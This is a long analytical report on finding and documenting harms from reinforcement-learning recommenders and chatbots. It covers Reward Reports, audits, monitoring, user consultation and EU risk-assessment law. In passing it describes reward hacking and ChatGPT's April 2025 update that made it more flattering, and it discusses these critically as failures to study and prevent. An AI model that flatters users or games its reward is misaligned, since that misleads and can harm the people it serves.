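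The incidents show two harms that can arise even when no RL policy learns a separate long-term strategy for each user. They therefore don't show what happens when a policy does, but a service that combines personalisation with RL could produce both harms.

### What a Reward Report contains

In both companies, the relevant facts were scattered among memos, test results and chat messages. Gilbert and colleagues propose collecting them in a Reward Report, organised around what the system optimises. Their white paper identifies four choices that designers of RL systems make and links a risk to each.

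One choice is the horizon, or how far ahead the system plans. If a self-driving car plans only moments ahead, it may brake hard just before every stop sign. If it plans many miles ahead, it may drive so slowly to save fuel that it enrages other drivers. A recommender with a long horizon might learn to recognise when someone is about to log off and intervene. Gilbert and colleagues call this risk *inappropriate flow*, where information passes between roles or parts of life that people had kept separate.

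The choice of reward creates a risk of reward hacking. Designers can investigate this with an *ablation study*, in which they remove one term from the reward, retrain the system and compare the results. If a video app's policy stops favouring quarrels after designers remove the term for comments, that term is the likely cause.

Designers also choose what the system can observe and do, a choice the white paper calls pruning information. A car might track its distance from other vehicles but ignore pedestrians' eyes and drivers' hand signals. If such cars filled a city, everyone else would have to move in ways the cars could detect, and the company would in effect be setting the rules of the road. Gilbert and colleagues call this risk *regulatory capture*, stretching a term that usually describes an agency serving the industry it is supposed to regulate.

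The fourth choice is whether to train several agents in one environment. Each agent adapts to the others, so a measure that was useful at first can quickly stop being useful, as Goodhart's law predicts. In the "flash crash" of 2010, trading algorithms reacted to one another and briefly reduced the market's value by about a trillion dollars. On a video app, one policy might choose clips while another chooses notifications, and each would learn from user behaviour that the other is changing.

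The pairings are too simple. A long horizon also gives a system more ways to hack its reward, and publishers on Facebook exploited the meaningful social interactions (MSI) formula though they were not trained agents. The four choices are more useful as a checklist than as an explanation of where harms come from.

Gilbert and colleagues divide the report itself into six sections:

1. **System details** records who runs the system, from when, and whom to contact.
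2. **Optimisation intent** covers the goal, the planning horizon, the measures in the reward and known ways in which similar systems have failed. It also lists *oversight metrics*, which the company watches but does not reward.
3. **Institutional interface** covers who is affected, what explanations they get and how they can contest a decision.
4. **Implementation** describes the reward, the algorithm, the data and any engineering tricks with a large effect.
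5. **Evaluation** gives the results of tests and asks how far they predict behaviour in use.
6. **System maintenance** sets the date of the next review, the events that would bring it forward, and a log of changes and the reasons for them.

The better-known *model card* describes a trained model's recommended uses, performance and known ethical problems. Gilbert and colleagues point out that even a new card with every version would not record why the designers chose a particular learning method, what they expected of it, or what evidence would prove them wrong. A model card for HH could truthfully have listed good scores. A Reward Report would have required the company to explain why it was adding thumbs-up data and to list flattery as a known failure, and someone might then have noticed that no test covered flattery.

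### A sample entry for the video app

Suppose the video app's engineers release the 30-day retention policy to a fifth of users. A shortened report, with invented figures, might read as follows:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| System | Next-clip policy, version 12, live from 1 March. Owner: feed team. |
| Target and horizon | 1 point for each user who opens the app 30 days later. One-day steps, γ = 0.99. |
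| Rejected alternatives | Seconds watched, because it favours clips that hold tired viewers. Thumbs-up presses, because few viewers press the button. |
| Expected effect | Retention rises from 61.0 to 61.2 per cent. Late-night viewing does not change. |
| Oversight metrics | Share of users who watch for over two hours after 1 a.m. Returns by people who have asked to delete their accounts. Views of new creators. |
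| Not observed | Sleep, mood, true age. |
| Trigger for revision | The late-night share is at least 10 per cent higher than in the holdout group for two weeks running. |
| Response | The safety lead, whose bonus does not depend on retention, halts the rollout. The team reconsiders the target within five working days. |
| Change log | 14 April: late-night share 1.13 per cent, against 1.00 in the holdout group, for two weeks. Rollout halted. The policy had learned to hold back favourite creators' clips until after midnight. |

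The trigger specifies a quantity, a comparison, a size and a period, so nobody can argue afterwards about whether the result counts. The prediction that late-night viewing would not change is just as important, because without it the team could look at the figures in April and decide it had expected them all along.

A numerical trigger only catches harms that somebody thought to measure. Gilbert and colleagues suggest that the company also give a defined group of affected people the power to trigger an audit. For this app, the group might include parents, or creators who have lost their audience.

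### Who has used Reward Reports

Gilbert and colleagues produced four examples, covering a game-playing system, a film recommender, a traffic-control project and BlenderBot 3, a chatbot that Meta released in August 2022 and planned to improve with feedback from users. Meta's team helped with the BlenderBot 3 example, which raised questions such as how often the company would retrain the model, which outputs would lead the company to take the chatbot offline, and who could veto its operation. The researchers also set up a public collection that anyone can contribute to.

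This is weak evidence of adoption. Meta's cooperation shows that a company will help researchers document an experimental chatbot, but not that it would keep such a report for a feed that earns most of its revenue. A company could also keep one privately without outsiders knowing.

Companies write partial equivalents of Reward Reports. The Facebook Papers include a series of notes explaining the MSI metric and memos announcing changes to it. OpenAI's account of the GPT-4o update covers the reward signals, the tests, the failure and the planned changes, which is much of what a Reward Report requires. But OpenAI wrote it after the harm, too late to state in advance what would change its mind.

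Facebook's experience also shows the limits of documentation. Its staff had recorded the target, the reasons for it, the side effects and several possible fixes. A Reward Report would have put these in one place, but someone with authority would still have had to act on it. Reports are likely to help most when a company has failed to notice a problem, as OpenAI did with its tests, and least when it has noticed the problem but prefers to keep the target.

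### Internal audits and live monitoring

In an internal audit, employees who did not build the system check it against a standard, using records that outsiders rarely see. These employees can look up which version each user received, rerun an old model, or trace a harmful recommendation back to the term in the formula that raised it. Gilbert and colleagues observe that audits usually check whether a system follows an existing rule, so they may miss a fault in the rule itself.

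Facebook's efforts to demote harmful posts show why auditors should check outcomes as well as procedures. The company could halve a post's score when its software judged the post bad, which usually pushed it well down people's feeds. But Nieman Lab reports that a few posts had scores as high as a billion, and half of that was still enough to reach the top. An auditor who checked only whether the software had halved the score would have missed this failure, which could have been found by counting how many people still saw the post.

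Live monitoring tracks a system while people use it, and on a large service it can detect very small changes. Suppose 1 per cent of users normally watch for over two hours after 1 a.m., and the company follows a random million users. Chance alone would move that share by about 0.01 percentage points, so a rise to 1.05 per cent would be unmistakable. Monitoring would not show what caused the rise, since a football tournament in another time zone could have the same effect. A holdout group would help to rule that out.

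Alarms also need a fixed baseline. Suppose an alarm sounds whenever late-night viewing rises by 5 per cent from one week to the next. If viewing grows by 1 per cent a week, the alarm will never sound, even though viewing will be 68 per cent higher after a year.

The main weakness is that staff find only what they look for. When ChatGPT began to affect some users badly in early 2025, OpenAI's investigators were searching for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, not psychological distress. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, one of the first signs came in March, when Altman and other executives received a series of strange emails from people who believed that ChatGPT had understood them as nobody ever had. Altman asked colleagues to investigate, but OpenAI still released an update in April that made ChatGPT more flattering.

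OpenAI later analysed a sample of conversations and estimated that 0.07 per cent of users, or 560,000 people, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. Small errors can easily distort estimates of such rare conditions. If the method wrongly flagged 5 in every 10,000 unaffected people, those errors would account for most of the figure. The estimate also doesn't show how many people became ill because of the chatbot. For monitoring, a change in the rate between versions would be more informative than the rate itself.

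Companies can also look for harms through open-ended research. In 2024, OpenAI and researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology surveyed more than 4,000 ChatGPT users and followed another 981 people for a month. A new, more human-sounding voice, which they had expected to matter, made no difference. The people who used ChatGPT most had the worst mental and social outcomes. This does not prove that heavy use is harmful, because lonely people may simply use it more, but it gave OpenAI a reason to be suspicious of a version that brought people back more often. OpenAI still released such a version in April 2025, partly because people returned to it more often.

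### The conflict of interest

People who look for harms inside a company usually report to people whose success depends on growth. Facebook's handling of MSI suggests how this affects priorities. In April 2018, staff found that the new target was reducing the number of daily Android users in India, and by the end of September the company had identified 11 countries where it used a different mix of MSI and video. Its data scientists confirmed the problem with angry reactions in 2019, but the weight on those reactions did not reach zero until late 2020. The comparison is only suggestive, because the two problems differed in difficulty as well as in how much they hurt the company. But removing the weight turned out not to reduce activity at all, which makes the delay harder to excuse.

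Public relations can influence the numbers in a formula. Metz quotes a July 2020 proposal in which staff had discussed with the communications department whether a weight of 0 or 0.5 for "angry" would be "more externally defendable". They chose 0, which seems to have been better for users too, but a department that protects the company's reputation will not always favour the safer number.

OpenAI faced similar pressure after it made ChatGPT safer. In October 2025, Nick Turley, who ran ChatGPT, told staff that the new version was not connecting with users. One goal in the accompanying memo was to raise daily users by 5 per cent before the end of the year. The company calls its aim "healthy engagement" and argues that people return because ChatGPT is useful. Many surely do, but a count of returning users also includes people who have become dependent, without separating the two groups.

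A company may also decide that it is safer not to investigate a harm, because an investigation creates a document that a whistleblower can leak or a claimant can use in court. If the company never investigates, it can call the harm unanticipated. Facebook did a good deal of research on itself. *Youth Online Harms and Project Daisy* (2023) examines 19 internal studies from the Facebook Papers on harm to young people, which contain 70 recommendations. It also examines Project Daisy, an internal plan to make a post's like count less visible to the public. Once this work was disclosed, it became evidence against Facebook, and a rival that had done no such research would have had none to disclose.

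It is hard to establish how often companies avoid research for this reason, because there are few records of studies that were never run. Gretchen Krueger, who worked on policy research at OpenAI, tested its technology in 2020 with questions about eating disorders and suicidal thoughts, and found that it sometimes gave disturbing, detailed guidance. She later said that some of the harm to users "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen". Yet OpenAI did not study its users' emotional attachment to ChatGPT until 2024. Nothing published shows that the company held back out of fear of disclosure, and a fast-growing company has many other reasons to neglect such work.

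Companies would have less to gain from ignorance if the law required the same risk assessment from all of them. Even without such a law, a Reward Report could list the harms that staff had proposed to study. Managers could still refuse a proposal, but the report would name who refused and give the reason.

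## Consulting users and others affected

Staff who study their own system mostly find the harms they look for, but the people it affects may know of others. Viewers, for instance, know which evenings they regret having spent watching. Companies and researchers have consulted such people before and during design, while a system is running, and after something has gone wrong.

### Scenario workshops

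In a scenario workshop, a facilitator describes a planned system and someone using it, and a group works out what could go wrong and for whom. The focus groups in *A Multistakeholder Approach to Value-Driven Co-Design of Recommender System Evaluation Metrics* (2025) worked similarly for recommenders in digital archives. The researchers recruited 25 experts. Some provide material, build the system or use it, while others almost never interact with it but may be affected by it. To bring out disagreements, the researchers presented provocative statements, such as that nobody needs to know why the system recommended something as long as the recommendation is relevant. They then labelled the transcripts with known categories of value and looked for concerns that fit none of them.

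Those groups were deciding how to evaluate a recommender, but the same procedure would also work for predicting harms from our video app. The company might invite a teacher, a night-shift nurse, a new creator and someone who has deleted the app, and ask them to respond to the claim that people who come back every day must be getting something good out of it. If the teacher objects that some pupils come back because they can't stop, the company can turn that into a testable prediction and add it to the Reward Report.

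A workshop can produce a long list of worries even if none of them comes true. The company should therefore keep the list and note a year later which of the predicted harms have occurred, along with any that nobody predicted.

### Letting people design the objective

Participatory design began in Scandinavia in the 1960s, when researchers involved workers in planning their own jobs and workplaces. It is defined by designers sharing control over a technology with the people who will live with it. Value-sensitive design also includes people who are affected by a system but don't use it, as *From Fitting Participation to Forging Relationships* (2024) explains. *De-centering the (Traditional) User* (2025) describes how to turn values into something an engineer can measure. For example, a listener might value a useful music service, which leads to goals such as accurate and varied recommendations,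 and each goal then gets a metric.

In *WeBuildAI*, Lee, Kusbit and colleagues (2019) let people set an algorithm's objective. They worked for a year with 412 Food Rescue, an American charity whose volunteers drive surplus food from shops to organisations that feed people. Its dispatchers often chose recipients for convenience, and 20 per cent of the organisations got 70 per cent of the donations. Sending food farther away would help poorer areas but give volunteers longer drives.

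Participants compared pairs of possible recipients that differed in factors such as distance, local poverty and time since the last donation. Software used these choices to build a model of each person's priorities. Participants could also write their own scoring rules, and then picked whichever model represented them better. For each donation, every model ranks the possible recipients, and the Borda rule combines the rankings. With three possible recipients, a first place earns 2 points, a second place 1 and a third place 0, and the recipient with the most points tops the list that a dispatcher sees. On past data, the algorithm spread donations more fairly than the dispatchers had, without making deliveries less efficient.

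The project started with 23 participants, of whom 15 finished. All but one were white. The people who eat the food did not participate, partly because they rarely know where it comes from, so staff at the recipient organisations represented them. Lee and colleagues acknowledge both gaps and planned to recruit more widely.

The matching algorithm is neither RL nor personalised, and it doesn't learn from people's reactions. The project shows that people without technical training can set an objective when the trade-off is already clear, but it is weaker evidence that they would spot a harm in a system that learns its own tactics.

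### What people choose and what they say they want

Once a service is running, researchers can ask people whether they are glad they used it. In *Before You Scroll Again*, Ahmed, Enkmann and colleagues (2026) followed 21 people, mostly students, for a week and surveyed them about 1,445 social media sessions. The gap between how long people had meant to stay and how long they felt they had stayed predicted regret about twice as strongly as session length. When the researchers included both in one model, the effect of session length fell by half. People regretted sessions more at night and after using a productivity app, when they had something better to do.

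The sample is small, and regret may have distorted people's memory of what they intended. But larger studies that Ahmed and colleagues review support the main finding. In one, covering 86,402 sessions of app use, whether people had opened the app for a purpose or out of habit predicted how meaningful or problematic a session felt, but the length of the session did not.

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) uses a mathematical model to explain why users' behaviour can be a misleading guide to what they want. It compares a platform to a host whose guest has eaten a whole bowl of crisps. The host refills the bowl, but the guest wishes the host would take it away.

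In their model, each user has a reflective self and an impulsive self. The reflective self gets a value v from each video, compared with W from doing something else. After each video it wants another with probability q, and once it has had enough, further videos are worth nothing to it. The impulsive self insists on another video with probability p, whatever the reflective self wants. A session therefore has one phase that the user wants and another in which the user can't stop:

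Expected number of videos = 1 / (1 − q) + p / (1 − p)

Expected net benefit = (v − W) / (1 − q) − pW / (1 − p)

Suppose v is 2 and W is 1.

| Feed | q | p | Videos per session | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.90 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Harder to stop | 0.90 | 0.80 | 14 | 6 |
| Harder still to stop | 0.90 | 0.90 | 19 | 1 |
| Interesting for longer | 0.95 | 0 | 20 | 20 |

The last two feeds look almost identical to a company that counts videos, although one is worth twenty times as much to the user. If p rises slightly further, to just over 0.909, the net benefit falls below zero and the reflective self stops opening the app. The company sees engagement climb steadily until the user suddenly quits. If p is the only thing the company can change, the feed that maximises viewing leaves the user with no net benefit.

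Kleinberg and colleagues assume that the platform wants to make people happy and that users' tastes stay fixed, so their result doesn't depend on greed or preference shift. It applies to any system that optimises engagement, including an adaptive ranker. A company could tell the two feeds apart by asking people whether they had stayed longer than they meant to. It should also ask whether they regret staying, because the model assumes that the reflective self is always right, but someone who stays an extra half hour for a wonderful documentary may be glad of it.

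### Instagram's survey of bad experiences

In the summer of 2021, Instagram ran one of the largest known surveys of harm on a social media service. Slides by its owner, Meta (2024), which became public as a court exhibit, explain the method. Staff drew up a list of 22 kinds of bad experience from earlier surveys, interviews, user reports and app-store reviews. They asked each user in a random sample about five of the 22, chosen at random, and followed up on one that the user had experienced. The Center for Countering Digital Hate's *7 Ways Meta is Harming Kids* puts the sample at almost 240,000.

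In the previous seven days, 51.6 per cent of respondents had experienced at least one of the five problems they were asked about. The share was 54.1 per cent among those aged 13 to 15 and 31.2 per cent among those over 44. In the youngest group, 27.4 per cent of girls had felt worse about themselves because of other people's posts, compared with 14.6 per cent of boys. Boys were more often the target of bullying.

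Asking about all 22 problems would have produced a higher headline figure, but the figure does not measure serious harm, because the list includes app crashes and too many adverts.

Arturo Bejar, a former head of user protection at Facebook who returned as a consultant on Instagram, compared survey results like these with the company's other records. *Written Testimony of Arturo Bejar* (Bejar, 2023) reports that 51 per cent of users had a bad experience each week, that 1 per cent of those users reported the offending content, and that 2 per cent of those who reported it got it taken down. Out of every 10,000 users, 5,100 had a bad experience, 51 reported it and about one got the content removed. A company that counted only reports would have missed 99 per cent of the people affected. Bejar says that the figures senior managers quoted publicly grossly understated the harm.

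A survey that asked about unwanted sexual advances gave a far better idea of the scale of the problem than the number of reports did, even though its first estimate was wrong by a factor of two. The research team initially put the share of 13- to 15-year-olds who had received such advances in the past week at 24.4 per cent, and later revised it to 13 per cent. A third of respondents also dropped out before the end. These flaws lend some support to Instagram's head, Adam Mosseri, who has called self-reported surveys "notoriously problematic", according to Claims Journal (2026).

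The survey is less informative about ranking. More than two thirds of those who had received unwanted advances said they came in private messages, and nearly all the senders were strangers. The feed may have helped some of those strangers find their targets, but the survey can't show that. Staff also asked the same questions of a holdout group that had not received recent safety changes. Users with the changes reported fewer disturbing images and more worries about privacy than the holdout group. Surveying groups with different rankers in the same way would show whether a ranker changes how often people have bad experiences.

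None of the survey's 22 questions was about lost sleep or being unable to stop using Instagram, so even honest answers would not have shown it if the app had kept half its teenage users awake. The questions came largely from what users had already told the company, and people who stay up too late may blame themselves instead of the app and so not report it.

Consultation failed in another way when Facebook surveyed users to help choose the weights for "meaningful social interactions". Respondents may well have been right about which comments and messages they found meaningful, but no one could have predicted from their answers how publishers and political parties would adapt to the new weights.

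### Complaints and incident reports

People can also report harms that nobody has asked about. In 2019 Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, invited stories about regrettable experiences on YouTube and deliberately left "regrettable" undefined. One parent wrote that a ten-year-old girl had looked for dance videos, come across videos promoting extreme dieting, and begun to restrict what she ate and drank. A single unverified story can't establish what caused her behaviour, but it is a reason to check what the system recommends to children who watch dance videos.

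Mozilla's *YouTube Regrets* (2021) describes the larger project that followed. A browser extension let volunteers report a video and, if they wished, the last few pages that led to it. Of the 37,380 people who installed it, 1,662 sent 3,362 reports between July 2020 and May 2021.

Recommended videos made up 71 per cent of the reports, but YouTube has said that recommendations drive about 70 per cent of viewing time, so that figure alone is weak evidence against them. Mozilla's better evidence is that volunteers were 40 per cent more likely to report a video YouTube had recommended than one they had searched for. Part of that difference may be because people are less inclined to complain about a video they chose to look for.

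Mozilla acknowledges that its volunteers were not typical users and that it can't tell from the reports why YouTube recommended anything. Volunteers also couldn't know whether YouTube's RL policy or another component had selected a video. The data couldn't show which patterns of use lead to regret. A harm that builds up over weeks would barely show in a trail of at most five pages.

Reviewers judged that only about 12 per cent of the reported videos should have been removed or kept out of recommendations under YouTube's own rules. At Facebook, Bejar similarly found that well over 90 per cent of the problems people reported broke no rule. In half of the cases that teenagers described as most intense, the content looked harmless to outsiders. Moderators who look for forbidden posts will miss such harms, which depend on who sees the post and what it means to them.

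Bejar's team therefore changed what it asked. With teenagers' help, it wrote and tested questions about what was happening, what the person felt and how strongly. After the redesign, the share of 13- and 14-year-olds who completed the process once they had started it rose from 11 to 82 per cent, even though the new version had more steps. When Bejar returned in 2019, those tools were gone.

For a learning system, a report of harm is much more useful if the company attaches the policy version, the user's recent recommendations and a note of which items were exploratory. Staff can then look for other people who received a similar sequence. The form should let people describe the harm in their own words, and a parent or partner should be able to file a report too.

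The number of complaints is a poor guide to how common a harm is. If 1 per cent of affected people complain, each complaint represents a hundred people, but the share who complain probably varies a great deal between harms. For example, people will readily report a crash but may never report a humiliating habit.

### When the system has changed the people being asked

Heavy users may sincerely approve of a feed because it has changed their standards, which makes any survey of them hard to interpret.

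Kanwal and Tran argue that people may have no settled preference for a survey to find. They review research showing that people often come to value an option more after choosing it, especially if their preference was weak to begin with. Answers also depend on the wording and order of questions, so asking people what they want influences what they want. For example, people favour a medical treatment more when they hear how many patients survive than when they hear how many die, even if the numbers are equivalent.

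The company could consult people before the app has influenced them. When they sign up, it could ask how much they would like to use the app and what would make them regret joining, then show them their answers three months later. If someone who wanted twenty minutes a day now watches for two hours, either they have discovered something they enjoy or the app has worn down their resistance. The company can't tell which from the earlier answer alone, but it can use the difference to decide whom to interview.

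Other people can judge from outside, though each group has its own bias:

- New users have not yet adapted to the system, but they know little about living with it.
- Former users know what it was like and have had time to recover. They are also disproportionately people who disliked it. In Kleinberg and colleagues' model, however, people quit when a feed becomes too hard to stop watching, so a survey of current users leaves out some of the worst affected.
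- Relatives notice missed meals and bad moods that the user plays down, but a parent may also disapprove of an app that is doing a lonely teenager good.

Researchers can avoid some of these biases by choosing at random who takes a break. Kleinberg and colleagues cite experiments in which people who stopped using social media seemed no less happy, and some seemed happier. Tech Oversight (2025), a campaign group, says that court filings describe a similar study at Meta, in which people who gave up Facebook and Instagram for a week reported less anxiety, depression and loneliness. The group says Meta halted the study and did not publish it. Participants in such studies know they have stopped, so they may report the improvement they expect. A week is also too short to undo years of habit.

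A company could measure the distortion more directly by delaying personalisation for a random group of new users. After three months, it would describe the same pattern of use to both groups and ask whether they would be content with it. If the group with personalisation approved much more often, the system would have changed how people judge that pattern. The company still wouldn't know which group was right, but it would know how far to discount the approval of its current users.

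Adaptation of this kind mostly makes people more content, so complaints from heavy users deserve more weight than their praise. Complaints can also be unreliable, though, because people may say they regret their screen time when they think they are supposed to.

### Who is left out, and who decides

In-app surveys reach only people who still use the app. An internal Facebook study of teenagers on Instagram was even more limited. Facebook noted in its annotations to the study's slides that the survey covered only accounts with up-to-date email addresses, was not representative of teenagers on the service, and used methods unsuitable for studying causes. The company added these cautions when it published the slides in 2021, after unfavourable press coverage, but they are fair.

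Recruiting people who are harder to reach takes time and trust. *RelAItionship Building* (2025), based partly on interviews with five AI researchers, finds that results depend on the relationships researchers form with participants, and recommends that projects document how they recruited people. Some engineers now use language models instead of recruiting people. In *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (2026), one language model plays a stakeholder and another a facilitator, and their conversation produces the terms of a reward function. This may be an easy way to think of objectives that a team has overlooked. But a language model hasn't experienced an app's effects, such as lost sleep, so it can't report a harm that nobody has yet described.

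Consultation also achieves little if the people consulted have no power. *The Participatory Turn in AI Design* (2023) reviewed 80 papers on participatory AI and found that most projects asked people about details of a system but did not let them make the key decisions. *Recommending With, Not For* (Ekstrand et al., 2025) distinguishes co-design, in which people contribute ideas and feedback during design, from full co-production, in which they are equal partners at every stage.

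Instagram's users had told the company a lot, but they depended on executives to act on it. Bejar emailed the survey findings to Mark Zuckerberg and other leaders in October 2021. By his account, Zuckerberg never replied, and two years later teenagers still couldn't flag a message as an unwanted sexual advance. Tests of Project Daisy, a plan to hide like counts, found that it improved teenagers' well-being but reduced engagement and measures related to revenue, according to the Shorenstein Center. Teenagers had no say in how the company weighed these effects.

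Users would have more power if they could help choose the reward function. *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions* (Shi and Knox, 2026) describes a process for people who aren't engineers. These people break a task into basic objectives, choose measurable outcomes to represent them, and weight each outcome by saying which of two courses of events they prefer.

Suppose the video app's reward for a month is the number of new favourite creators a viewer finds, minus w for each night they watch past 1 a.m. The viewer would rather have a month with 6 new favourites and 3 late nights than one with 12 and 6. The reward agrees with this choice if

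6 − 3w > 12 − 6w, so w > 2

The viewer would also rather have 10 favourites and 2 late nights than 5 and 1, which requires

10 − 2w > 5 − w, so w < 5

Two answers have narrowed the weight to between 2 and 5, and further questions would narrow it more. Engineers can also check a finished reward function against such choices. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) introduces a score that measures how closely a reward function's ranking of outcomes matches a person's. In a study with 11 people, those who had the score found the work easier and were more likely to choose reward functions that led to better policies.

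Comparing whole months suits RL better than rating single clips, because people can object to where a sequence of clips leads. They can also answer in advance, before the app can change them. But users can only weigh outcomes that the app records, and someone still has to combine the answers of people who disagree. The Borda rule could combine them for a shared policy, though the majority could outvote a small group with a serious problem.

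A reward that users choose is still a proxy for what they want. For example, a policy trained on the reward above incurs no penalty for keeping a viewer up until 12:55 a.m. every night. A viewer who chose the penalty on late nights in order to sleep more would have failed to foresee this harm, as a company's engineers might have. Users who help to choose a reward therefore need to see what the policy has learned to do with it and be able to change their answers.

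## Legal duties to assess and disclose risk

Researchers can only recommend that companies consult their users, write Reward Reports and publish unfavourable test results, but legislators can make some of this compulsory. European and British laws require large services to look for risks in their own design, and let regulators demand records that outside auditors never see.

These laws mostly apply to any automated system that selects or orders what people see, whether or not it uses RL. Regulators reveal little about how a particular system learns. Most of their evidence concerns engagement-based ranking in general and can't show whether a system's learned policy plans ahead.

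### European data-protection law

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied across the European Union since 2018, governs what organisations may do with information about identifiable people. Greene and colleagues argue that it only partly addresses the dangers of RL personalisation. Three provisions that might be expected to reveal harms fit RL poorly.

Under Article 5, a company must collect personal data for specified and explicit purposes. A delivery firm can easily comply, because it collects addresses to deliver parcels. An RL policy partly selects its own data by exploring, which is why Greene and colleagues call its data collection "unspecifiable". Suppose the video app's policy learns to recognise tired viewers from how slowly they swipe. Nobody decided to collect data on tiredness, so the privacy notice doesn't mention it. A company could reply that a purpose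 is a goal rather than a method, and that "maximise minutes watched" is specific. That is a fair point, and users would learn more from those words in a privacy notice than from "personalise your experience".

Article 35 of the GDPR requires an impact assessment before any processing likely to put people's rights at high risk. The company must describe the processing and its purpose, judge whether it is necessary, and list the risks and safeguards. It must review the assessment when the risk changes and, where appropriate, seek the views of the people affected. The assessment is much like a Reward Report, except that the company doesn't have to publish it. The company must consult a regulator only if it concludes that the risk would remain high without further safeguards, so a company that finds few risks has little to disclose. The company also does the first assessment before the policy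 has learned any tactics.

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people a right not to be subject to fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects. Where an exception applies, people can usually ask for a human to review the decision. This protection works for a refused loan, but a feed makes perhaps 200 automated decisions a day about each viewer, and hardly any of them is significant alone. If a clip kept an insomniac up until dawn, a person reviewing it would find the clip itself harmless.

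People's right to a copy of their own data has probably done more to expose how feeds behave. Data-donation studies rely on this right, and auditors used it to ask TikTok what data it held on their artificial accounts.

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus. It would introduce a common template for impact assessments and make it easier for companies to justify automated decisions as necessary for a contract. Neither change would make the assessments public or cover the combined effect of many small decisions. The draft would also let companies refuse access requests from people who abuse the right for purposes other than protecting their data. Researchers would lose one of their best tools if companies could apply that wording to data donation.

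### What the Digital Services Act adds

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) of 2022 puts its strictest duties on services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. The news site Bot Mutiny reports in *TikTok For You Feed Breaches DSA, EU Finds* (2026) that the Commission has designated ChatGPT as a very large search engine. These duties therefore now extend beyond feeds to at least one assistant trained with RL.

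| Articles | Duty | What it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| 27 and 38 | Explain the main criteria the recommender uses, and offer a version without profiling | Which signals matter most, though not their exact weights |
| 34 and 35 | Assess systemic risks every year and reduce them | What the company admits could go wrong |
| 37 | Pay for a yearly independent audit | Whether an outsider thinks the company met each duty |
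| 40 | Give data to regulators and approved researchers | Internal records, including how the company tested its algorithms |
| 42 | Publish the assessments and audits, with confidential parts removed | Part of the above |

Article 34 is the closest thing in European law to a duty to look for unanticipated harm. A company must assess risks in four areas: illegal content, fundamental rights, elections and public security, and health and the protection of minors. It must also consider how the design of its recommender affects these risks. The law firm Slaughter and May says this scheme relies on "self-incrimination", because companies must tell the regulator why their own services are dangerous.

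Companies must also assess these risks before they launch a feature that is likely to have a critical effect on them. This rule is hard to apply to a system that keeps learning. If the video app retrains its policy every night, it will run about 365 versions between annual assessments without anyone launching a new feature. A sensible company would treat a change to the reward as a launch, but the Act doesn't say that it must.

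An auditor gives a positive or negative opinion on whether the company met each duty. To judge whether the company identified its risks diligently, the auditor has to consider what it might have left out, but the company chooses and pays the auditor. These opinions have not been enough to ensure good assessments. According to the Irish broadcaster RTÉ, an EU official told reporters that the Commission had found "really serious shortcomings" in several of TikTok's risk assessments.

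Researchers can apply for internal data under Article 40 if their work would help to detect or understand systemic risks. This could give them records of what each user saw, which sock puppets can't supply. But applicants must explain in advance what data they need and why, and this hampers open-ended searches. Companies have also resisted a simpler duty to let researchers use public data. In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing such access, and it has made a preliminary finding against TikTok on the same subject.

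### What companies have admitted

In its 2025 risk assessment, TikTok acknowledges that recommendations based on past engagement may narrow what people see, and that repeatedly watching such "Concentrated Content" may harm them even when every video follows the rules. Isola (2026), in *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?*, examined how the company assessed this risk. TikTok gave one set of ratings to a whole category of risks, which also includes extended use and social comparison. It rated the category's severity "Medium-High", its probability "Likely", and the risk remaining after safeguards "Medium". The category could still be rated "Medium" even if one of these risks got much worse.

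The main safeguard is "dispersion", software that avoids showing a series of similar videos on certain themes. TikTok doesn't say how much repetition it allows. Its evidence for the Medium rating includes the number of videos it removed for breaking its rules on self-harm and dangerous challenges. As Isola points out, dispersion applies to videos that don't break the rules, so the removals don't show whether dispersion works.

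TikTok has had the means to produce better evidence. *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful 'rabbit holes'* (Martin, 2026) describes the case of Chase Nasca, a 16-year-old who took his own life in 2022 after viewing a stream of videos about sadness and suicide. According to an internal review reported by Bloomberg, he was in a control group of about 10 per cent of users from whom TikTok had withheld changes meant to prevent repeated exposure to harmful subjects. With a control group that size, a company can measure precisely how much its safeguard reduces repeated exposure. But it can also keep withholding the safeguard from those users long after it has reason to think that the safeguard protects people.

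ECNL (2026), a civil-society organisation, found that TikTok also rated the remaining risk to fundamental rights as Medium without giving the assessment behind that rating. In *From First to Second Iteration*, Liberties and EPD compared how the first two rounds of published assessments covered elections and public debate, and found no substantive progress in how companies understood the risks.

Meta's assessments sort risks into 22 "problem areas" that match its internal teams. *Measuring Risk* (Chapman and Steinberg, 2026) objects that this doesn't clearly connect a product's design to the risk it creates. Sorting risks this way also leaves no obvious place for a harm that no team is responsible for, such as harm caused by the order in which individually harmless clips are shown.

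TikTok names extended use, repetition, social comparison and dangerous challenges as risks in this category. Researchers and campaigners had described all four before 2025, so the assessment is useful as an admission but reveals no new kind of harm.

### What the internal records contained

Chapman and Steinberg compared these assessments with internal documents that emerged from American lawsuits. Internal TikTok studies found that 19 per cent of users aged 13 to 15, and 25 per cent of those aged 16 or 17, were active between midnight and 5 a.m. Compulsive use was described as "rampant" in one strategy document. Half of the former users in one internal study cited time management as a problem, and 23 per cent said they had spent too much time on the app. TikTok had measured some of the harm that a good risk assessment would cover.

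TikTok also limited how much its remedies could reduce use. According to a complaint by the state of Kentucky, a senior executive wrote that the company could accept a 5 per cent drop in time spent by minors and excessive users from screen-time tools. The heaviest tenth of users aged 13 to 17 spent at least 242 minutes a day on the app, so a teenager at that threshold would still watch for about 3 hours and 50 minutes after a 5 per cent drop. A company could describe such a tool in a risk assessment without mentioning that managers had approved it on condition that it reduced use only slightly.

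These documents are limited as evidence. Plaintiffs and their experts chose most of them, many are undated, and some predate TikTok's current safety features. The companies also say they have not had a full chance to respond. Some of the numbers are hard to interpret. According to one document, 10 million users spent more than six hours a day on TikTok, which the company labelled "objective harmful usage". Chapman and Steinberg presume that these users were American minors, but the same document puts six hours at the 99th percentile. If 10 million people are the top 1 per cent, there must be a billion users in total, which is roughly TikTok's worldwide audience of all ages.

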